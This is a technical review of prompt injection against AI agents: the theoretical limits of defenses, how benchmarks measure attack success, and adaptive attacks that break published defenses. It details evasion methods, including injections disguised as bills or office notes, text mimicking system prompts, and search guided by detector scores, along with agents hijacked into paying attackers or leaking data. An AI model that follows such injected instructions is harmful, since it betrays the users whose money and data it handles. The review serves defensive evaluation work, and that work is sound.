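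Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the model's ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a substitute. Prompts generated by the substitute turned the chat model's average behavior negative after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The result supports their account of how a prompt shifts behavior, but it does not show that the original model contains a component like the substitute.

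They also point out that better alignment makes the required prompt longer, so a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. Such a limit would be awkward for an email assistant, which has to read messages much longer than five sentences.

### A theorem about rewriting prompts

Instead of rejecting a suspicious prompt, a defense can rewrite it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no rewriting defense can have all of these properties:

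- It is continuous, so similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility by leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem assumes that prompts form a connected space, with no gaps, and that risk varies smoothly across it. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each number is the prompt's risk, and anything below 0.5 is safe. The defense leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because the defense is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, although that prompt is not safe.

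This failure may be very small. The same defense could turn every prompt x above 0.5 into 1 − x, which is safe, so its only failure would be one prompt of exactly borderline risk. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a larger unsafe region remains only if risk also rises faster near the boundary than the defense can reduce it.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, but Lean can't establish that real prompts form a connected space. Text consists of separate symbols, and a filter that accepts one prompt and rejects a similar one is not continuous. They explicitly exclude such filters, along with training, output filters and human review. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete defense must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite, as any filter that returns a standard error message already does.

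### The claim that models cannot mark privilege

Security experts often make a broader claim that does not depend on these theorems. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", meaning that nothing in a model records which words have authority. They argue that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to exploit. Attackers can include delimiters in their own text, claim a higher priority, or target a second model added as a defense. They conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs".

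Schneier said in August 2025 that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science" (Berkman Klein Center, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). These claims are about current systems and current science, and they do not rule out a future design that succeeds.

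Taken literally, the claim that no mechanism exists is too strong. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites research on segment embeddings, which add a privilege level to the model's internal representation of each piece of text. Another design, ASIDE, gives instructions and data different representations from the model's first layer onward. An attacker can't forge these marks by typing them, but the model still has to learn to act on them, and the research on role confusion showed that models can easily give genuine marks too little weight. A more defensible claim is that no one has yet shown how to guarantee that a model will treat text according to its mark.

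*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* tries to turn the informal claim into a theorem. The paper requires a model's decisions about refusals, tool calls and memory to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how the attacker encodes it. For example, adding meaningless characters to an email should not change whether the assistant fetches a page.

Part of the argument concerns how well anyone could infer a text's source from the model's internal representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

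½(1 − TV),

where TV measures the difference between the two sets of representations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If TV were 0.98, the best possible guess would be wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, where a word has the same representation whoever wrote it. At later stages, where the model combines each word with its context, the paper assumes the overlap instead of proving it.

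The main proof also concludes too much. Training on a finite number of encodings cannot guarantee correct behavior on all the others, but it doesn't follow that the model must fail on one of them. A child who has practiced only a finite number of sums may still have learned to add. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the requirement perfectly. The proof therefore supports the paper's more cautious statement that training alone cannot guarantee perfect prevention. The paper also excludes systems in which separate software decides whether to allow a tool call.

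### What OpenAI and the UK's cyber security agency say

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection. David C advises developers to be wary of products that claim to stop the attack and to look for ones whose makers understand how they reduce it. According to the post, a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

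OpenAI takes a similar view of the problem but is more optimistic about managing it. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI expects to reduce the risk materially by finding new attacks with an automated attacker and training the agent to resist them. The post doesn't report attack success rates before and after this training, so readers can't judge how much it reduced the risk.

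OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, which is manipulating people by deceiving them. If so, a defense has to recognize deception as well as suspicious wording, and deception is harder to define. Both organizations offer expert judgments, not proofs, and OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading customers that the remaining risk is acceptable.

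### From "never eliminated" to "never safe enough"

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* concludes that it is hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents until someone fundamentally solves the problem. This conclusion requires both that attacks are impossible to eliminate and that developers can neither make successful attacks rare enough nor limit the harm they cause.

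The theorems prove that certain attack prompts exist, but they don't show how often real attackers will find them or how often those prompts will work against a particular product. David C notes that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a developer who monitors failed tool calls may catch them early. SQL injection became rare in practice, but this took more than a decade and depended on a structural fix that language models lack.

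Even a low success rate may be too high when an attacker can make many attempts. Whether it is tolerable depends on how much harm one success can do.

Developers can sometimes limit the harm even if the model always obeys the attacker. The fence theorem allows for such a model, so the theorem is compatible with every impossibility result described here. David C similarly recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion.

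The Decoder's conclusion therefore depends on what the banking agent can do. If the agent can only read transactions and show Alice a summary, an injection might mislead her but cannot move her money. If it can pay any invoice that arrives by email, an attacker can profit from one mistake by the agent. A spending cap would limit the loss, but it would also block large legitimate payments, and the agent would still have to judge each invoice below the cap.

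## Attack success rates and what they measure

A developer who accepts that some attacks will succeed needs to know how often they do. Most papers report an attack success rate (ASR), usually from a benchmark such as AgentDojo. The ASR depends on the attacks and test cases as well as on the defense.

### How AgentDojo turns cases into scores

AgentDojo simulates four applications: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. Each application has a stored state, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, which the agent reads and changes by calling tools. For each application, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote user tasks and a smaller set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same application.

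| Application | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one workspace case, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants the agent to email them a security code. The software places the attacker's text where the agent will find it while doing the user's task. After the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met. The ASR is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal was met. Utility without attacks is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes, so each task counts for about one percentage point.

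AgentDojo has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 cases, so two papers that give attack success rates on AgentDojo may have used different test cases.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In the original AgentDojo experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues were not surprised, because a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's instructions even when it tries. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task as an ordinary user request to check whether the agent can do it at all.

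### An average over chosen attacks

Let X(A, c) be 1 if attack A achieves its goal in case c, and 0 if it fails. Over N cases,

ASR(A) = (1/N) Σ X(A, c).

This is an average for one attack. An attacker who can pick the best attack for each case from a collection 𝒜 succeeds in a larger share:

(1/N) Σ max X(A, c), with the maximum taken over every A in 𝒜.

Suppose three wordings of an email each fool Alice's assistant in 10 cases out of 100, and no two wordings work in the same case. Each wording has an ASR of 10%, but an attacker who knows which one to use in each case succeeds in 30. An attacker who can write new wordings may do even better. A claim that no email can make the assistant leak Alice's account number must hold for the best wording an attacker could use, not just the average one.

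Debenedetti and colleagues tried four attack wordings against GPT-4o. Choosing the best one for each task raised the success rate by 10% over the best single wording. Using a wrong name had a larger effect. A message that addressed the model and the user in general terms succeeded 45.8% of the time, but one that used the wrong name for either succeeded only about 23% of the time. A tester who forgot to update a name could therefore roughly halve the measured success rate and make a defense look stronger than it is.

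The ASR also depends on which cases a benchmark includes. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers control much of what the agent reads, but one of the travel goals was never achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple defense in which the model selects the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted content. This cut the ASR to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker's goals required changing something. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The defense would probably have scored worse on a benchmark with more such cases.

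### What zero successes would show

Suppose a defended agent resists the attack in all 629 cases. If these were independent random trials with a true success rate p, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁶²⁹. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.48%.

The tester could then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 200.

But the 629 cases are not independent, since they reuse 27 attacker goals. If a model refuses to email security codes regardless of the user's request, the 40 workspace cases with that goal provide little more evidence than one. Counting only the 27 goals as independent trials raises the upper bound from 0.48% to 10.5%. If every case uses the same wording, the test also samples only one of the wordings an attacker could choose.

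*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo at a temperature of zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input, so repeating a test adds little information.

The main problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test, and a larger benchmark would not solve this. A million failures of one attack would show very precisely how rarely it works, but would provide almost no evidence about an attack that someone designs after studying the defense.

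### How the rate grows with attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks collected from a public red-teaming competition. Anthropic explains in the system card, its report on the model's testing, that Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against several models. The test was therefore harder than one using a random sample of the competition's attacks.

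According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios, leaving only the hard ones. The data closely fit a very simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

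| Attempts | Reported | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The figures are equally consistent with two possibilities. In one, 37% of the scenarios are safe, and the success rate stays at 63% however long the attacker continues. In the other, 59% of the scenarios have a 7.9% chance of success per attempt and the remaining 41% have a 0.1% chance, so the success rate reaches about 85% after a thousand attempts. Tests that stop at a hundred attempts can't distinguish between these possibilities, so they don't establish that 37% of the scenarios are safe. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would achieve higher rates than the ones it published.

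Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model. In a coding environment, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) in 0.3% of cases with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 17.7% and 70.0%. Comparing the two models is more informative than looking at either model's rates alone, because both faced the same attacker with the same budget.

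In a second Shade test, the models operated a computer through its screen, and no attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded even after 200 attempts. The test probably had only 14 scenarios, because every rate reported at 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, such as 28.6% and 85.7%. Zero successes in 14 independent scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. A test this small would also explain why Anthropic's safeguards appeared to make Sonnet 4.5 less secure, since the rise in its attack success rate from 85.7% to 92.9% would be a difference of one scenario.

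### Figures for later models

Anthropic has continued to publish attack success rates for each new model, and the rates have fallen on most tests. The table gives some of the figures that VentureBeat and The Decoder took from its 2026 system cards.

| Model | Test | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
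| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, no safeguards | Average per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

These rows do not form a trend, because only the last two compare models on the same test with the same number of attempts. Opus 4.6 scored far worse with a graphical interface than Opus 4.5 had a few months earlier, although no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. Either the newer model was more vulnerable or the attacks were stronger. Anthropic had said after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger attacks.

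Attack success rates also use different units. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. When every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the rate per scenario is never lower than the rate per attempt and can be much higher. The rate per scenario is the relevant one for judging whether a persistent attacker will get in.

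In the browser, safeguards outside the model cut the attack success rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With the safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports zero successes in 129 scenarios for Opus 5. If these scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share with a successful attack would be about 2.3%. This is strong progress against the attacks in Anthropic's test, but calling the problem "solved" would require knowing that nobody can build a better attacker.

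Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

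Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and objected to a reassuring summary placed above that result. Both statements can be true, because a model may improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Comparisons over time are harder when the benchmark changes, as when Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new one.

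Comparing companies is harder. The Decoder reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time on the benchmark where the rate for Opus 4.5 was 63%. Those models are now old, and for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. According to VentureBeat, this was the only part of the card that dealt with prompt injection. A high score means the model resists attacks OpenAI already had, so nobody can convert it into a success rate for an attacker allowed 200 new attempts.

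### AutoDojo and attacks that adapt

Ma and colleagues built the AutoDojo benchmark on AgentDojo, replacing the fixed attack with the six-round search they used against Progent. Before each rewrite, the attacking model generates possible reasons why some earlier injections worked better than others. The same injection must work across several user requests, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

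Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with five models on 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel applications. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that remove suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, and DataFilter is a language model trained to do the same.

| Defense | Utility without attacks | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
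| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both had an attack success rate of zero on the static test, so someone choosing between them on that evidence would have picked PIGuard, which preserved more utility. Their attack success rates differed on the adaptive test. In one banking case, PIGuard deleted most of the standard injection but let through an adapted version that resembled an ordinary bill and contained no sentence that read as an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

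Rewording the attacks hardly helped against CaMeL, whose adaptive ASR was at most 0.2 percentage points above its static ASR on all five models. However, CaMeL reduced utility from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On four of the five models, it reduced utility more than any other defense tested.

An undefended model can also have a static ASR near zero. The standard attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in one of 389 cases (0.3%). PIGuard prevented that single success and reduced utility from 70.2% to 47.4%. A paper that reported only the defended model's ASR would credit the defense with the model's own resistance. Adapted attacks raised the undefended rate to only 1.8%, so the model's resistance did not depend entirely on recognizing the standard wording.

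Adapting the attack sometimes made it less successful. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate fell from 50.4% to 34.7%. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what adaptation added, so they required the search to produce new text even when the original did better. As in the Progent retest, the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk.

The attack success rate (ASR) against PIGuard ranges from 0% to 30.8%, depending on the attacker and how long it searches. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached 26.0% with two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. The best of four earlier automated attacks reached 18.1% with the same budget as the six-round search. Telling AutoDojo why each injection had failed reduced its ASR to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent then ignored.

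Ma and colleagues ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals. A difference of one or two percentage points between defenses may be noise, but PIGuard's rise from 0% to 28% is far too large to be noise.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When an evaluation has thousands of runs, a program usually judges whether each attack succeeded. AgentDojo uses ordinary code to inspect the final state, for example to check whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model for this because a successful injection might also hijack the judge.

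Code applies its success criterion consistently, but the criterion can miss real harm. The travel goal that no attack achieved required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the benchmark recorded an ASR of 0%, even though emailing the information alone would harm the user.

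The checks can also count an attack as failed when the agent was unable to carry it out, even if it did not resist. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace cases because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of them, apparently because the documents were too long. Each of those incomplete cases would have counted as a failed attack.

Where no simple check exists, testers use a model as the grader. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge attacks on its browser agent and found that it missed almost no successes but sometimes reported ones that had not happened. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate is

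ta + f(1 − a).

If 0.5% of attacks succeed and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate is about 1.5%, three times the true one. The error grows when a single reported success is enough to count a scenario as broken. If 100 attempts all fail and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the grader will wrongly mark the scenario as broken 63% of the time. Testers can correct this by reading the transcripts of the reported successes, which are few when a defense is good. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with the real failures. For a security test, a grader that raises false alarms is therefore safer than one that misses successful attacks.

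Testers also have to choose the denominator of the attack success rate. In Anthropic's browser test, different models visited different pages and so encountered different numbers of injections. Anthropic divided by the number of attacks each model encountered, so a model could not get a low rate by failing to reach the malicious page.

### What fixed attacks are good for

Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", but these sets are still useful when the attacks succeed. On GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack had an ASR of 51.7% against spotlighting and 58.6% against no defense. A developer who gets that result can reject spotlighting for this purpose without running an adaptive test, since an adaptive attacker can always use the standard attack.

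A fixed test also takes little effort to repeat, so a developer can run it after every change to a prompt or model. A sudden rise in the ASR shows that the change weakened the system. The same run measures how many legitimate tasks the defense prevents, which does not require guessing what an attacker will try. For example, PIGuard's loss of almost 23 points of utility on GPT-4o-mini was visible before anyone adapted an attack to PIGuard.

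## Published defenses retested by attackers who adapt

A fixed test can expose a weak defense, but someone has to design attacks against a promising one to find out whether it is secure. Image classifier researchers have done this for years. They study adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them obscured the gradient, a measure of how each small change to an image affects the classifier's answer. Standard attacks failed because they use the gradient to find adversarial images, but such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around the obscured gradient and broke six of the seven defenses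 completely and one partly.

Many creators of later defenses therefore ran adaptive attacks themselves before publishing. Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Some of these defenses had a theoretical motivation, including one that borrowed from error-correcting codes, which recover a message when noise corrupts part of it. The theory made that defense plausible but did not prove that every attack would fail.

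### The twelve-defense study

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues applied this approach to language models in a paper accepted to USENIX Security 2026. They tested twelve recent defenses that used a range of techniques. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

| Approach | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers |
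| Detection | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret checks | DataSentinel, MELON |

The researchers tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. They left out designs such as CaMeL that plan before reading untrusted content, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against them. The results therefore concern defenses that depend on a model's judgment and give no evidence about system-level defenses.

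The automated attacks all followed the same loop. A program proposed an attack, scored the defended system's response, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. The researchers used three kinds of search:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. They applied it only to RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better attacks. They used it against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and DataSentinel. The attacking model read the methods section of each defense's paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case.
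- **Model-guided search** has one language model rewrite earlier attempts, using comments and a score from 1 to 10 that another model provides. They used it against the other eight defenses, with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases.

In the model-guided search, a case counted as broken if any of the 800 attempts succeeded, so the ASRs below for those eight defenses are the share of cases broken, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers also held a human red-teaming competition, which the next section covers.

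### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that Spotlighting, which marks untrusted content, cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. When Nasr and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 28% of cases and the search succeeded in 99%, compared with 100% for the undefended model. The argument for Spotlighting depends on the model not acting on text it can recognize as untrusted. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user's task required, and the model took that step despite the marks.

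StruQ combines marking the data with training the model. Its software puts the request and the data in separate channels with reserved markers between them, and deletes imitations of those markers from the data. StruQ also trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data channel, to teach it to follow only the request. The paper reports success rates near zero for handwritten attacks, though attacks optimized with access to the model's weights often still worked.

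In the retest, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case. The attacker couldn't forge the reserved markers, but it could write text in the style of a system prompt, and the model followed it. StruQ had secured the markers without making the model depend on them. Ye and colleagues later measured the same gap in work on role confusion.

The StruQ result needs some care, because an attack succeeded if it made the answer begin with a chosen word. It didn't have to make an agent do something harmful. The researchers also found that when the attacker could choose the target word itself, it exploited the scoring by repeating a string many times. This earned a high score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so it showed little about StruQ.

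Meta SecAlign, a later defense from some of the same researchers, trains a model to prefer the answer it would give without the injection over the answer the attacker wants. Its paper reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attack. The search by Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96%. The training did slow the attacker down. In the cases that the search broke, it made a median of 37 attempts before its first success, compared with 14 against an undefended model of the same family and size.

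Meta SecAlign's creators trained it on examples from a few fixed templates and expected it to generalize to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same expectation failed for image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when developers kept re-optimizing the training attacks as the model learned.

### Detectors

Detectors are classifiers that screen incoming text for injections. Developers like them because adding one doesn't require changing the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. A detector can work only if malicious text differs from ordinary text in a way it can learn.

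PIGuard stopped every standard injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search succeeded in 71% of cases. Against the other three detectors it succeeded in at least 90%. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the score showed when a new wording had come closer to passing. Many of the successful injections read like office notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block many real notes. The detectors already blocked a lot of legitimate work. Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

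When the researchers used several detectors at once, the attacks still got past both the detectors and the model.

### Secret checks

DataSentinel and MELON look for the effects of an injection instead of its wording. DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret key and the untrusted text, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text as an injection. Its creators trained the detector in a game against an improving attacker and reported that it missed almost no injections, even in their own adaptive attacks.

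Nasr and colleagues retested DataSentinel on an application that classified messages by sentiment, and tried to make it classify them as spam or not spam instead. They also tried the reverse. The attack evaded the detector in every case, and the application performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The argument for DataSentinel depends on any injection that changes the application's task also disrupting the repetition of the key, but the attacker found text that redefined the task without disrupting the repetition.

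The attacker did badly at first. Midway through training it found a few examples that partly worked, and then it improved quickly. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before then and reported that DataSentinel had withstood an adaptive attack.

A second team broke DataSentinel by a different method. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes an attack that used the detector's weights to optimize a short suffix that evades detection. This attack required much more access than the first, but its success makes it less likely that the first result depended on an unusual choice of task.

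MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarize whatever the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so MELON flags the tool's output as containing an injection. The paper's title calls MELON a provable defense, and the paper reports an attack success rate near zero on AgentDojo.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke MELON in 76% of cases without information about its design, because some injections happened to trigger the malicious call only in the real run. When the attacker knew the full design and wrote injections to make the two runs differ, the rate rose to 95%. MELON's reasoning is sound when both runs make the same call, but an injection need not cause the same call in both, because the injected text can make the model's behavior depend on the task it has received.

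### What the defenses added to the model

To show how much each defense helped, Nasr and colleagues also ran the AgentDojo search against the same models undefended.

| Defense | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
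| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

With Gemini, only PIGuard made a large difference, and it also greatly reduced utility. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 cases, with no loss of utility. That is a benefit if it holds up, but the researchers ran the search only once per case and report that its results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini. Protect AI's figures also omit some attack goals that it made impossible, so its 81% rate does not show that it made GPT-5 Mini less secure.

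The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a standard test on that model would have given every defense a perfect score.

### Other retests with similar results

Zhan, Fang and colleagues published *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* in April 2025, six months before the twelve-defense study by Nasr and colleagues. Zhan and Fang's team bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates consistently over 50%.

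In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* retested seven of the defenses covered by the twelve-defense study. The researchers ran six adaptive attacks and recorded the highest success rate for each defense. On a small Qwen model, these rates averaged 41.8%, compared with 21.7% for static attacks. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

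Comparing the static and adaptive results probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the static figures come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 that the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. Even so, static attacks had low success rates against the strongest defenses, PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, while adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

The same paper offers a common explanation for the failures. A defense looks at some features φ(o) of an incoming text o and returns a decision δ, where 1 means block and 0 means accept. An attacker whose text is blocked needs only a different text o′ such that

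δ(φ(o′)) = 0, and o′ still causes the malicious action.

Since the attacker writes the text, the attacker controls everything the decision depends on. The decision doesn't use the user's request, the one input the attacker can't change. A defense called RETA therefore trains the model to reason before each action about whether the action serves the user's task. The reported average success rates for adaptive attacks are 2.9% and 3.8% on two models, which match seven and nine successes in 240 tests (six attacks on each of 40 cases).

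Checking the task helps only if the model judges the task correctly. DRIFT relies on a similar judgment, and adapted attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against it on two models. RETA's results come from its creators, so other researchers now need to test it with adapted attacks, as its creators did with the other seven defenses.

### Training against stronger attacks

*SecPO*, from October 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that better training can help. Its authors include creators of StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and they first confirmed that the Meta SecAlign method had failed against adaptive attacks. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, the method cut the static ASR on AgentDojo from 26.9% to 2.2%, but it cut the adaptive ASR only from 81.3% to 78.8% under a reproduction of the search by Nasr and colleagues.

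They identify two causes. One is that Meta SecAlign trained on weak attacks. The other lies in a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original so that it stays useful. For a poisoned input x_inj, the penalty in effect measured the distance between the distributions

π_trained(· | x_inj) and π_undefended(· | x_inj).

The undefended model often follows the injection, so the penalty pulled the trained model back toward following it. SecPO instead measures the distance to π_undefended(· | x_clean), the ideal response described in the first section. The trained model can then stay close to the undefended model without copying its tendency to follow injections.

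To strengthen the training attacks, the researchers had a language model make 240 attempts to improve the injection in each training example. They did this while training a small Llama model, then reused the saved injections to train Qwen. In a separate test on simple instructions, adaptive attacks succeeded 93.7% of the time against the Meta SecAlign method. Using the stronger training attacks lowered this rate to 60.9%, and adding the new penalty lowered it further to 13.3%.

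On AgentDojo, the search succeeded against the finished model in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), and the model completed as many ordinary tasks as before. With only 80 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. The authors conclude that "a model alone can be very robust", contrary to the usual lesson of the retests. The test used a different search from the one used in training, so the model had not merely memorized the training attacks. But nobody had designed an attack around SecPO's weaknesses, as Athalye and colleagues did for image defenses.

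Such an attacker might start by presenting an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's own task, as most of the remaining successful attacks did. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. The increase might discourage someone sending mass email, but it would hardly matter to someone trying to empty a company's bank account.

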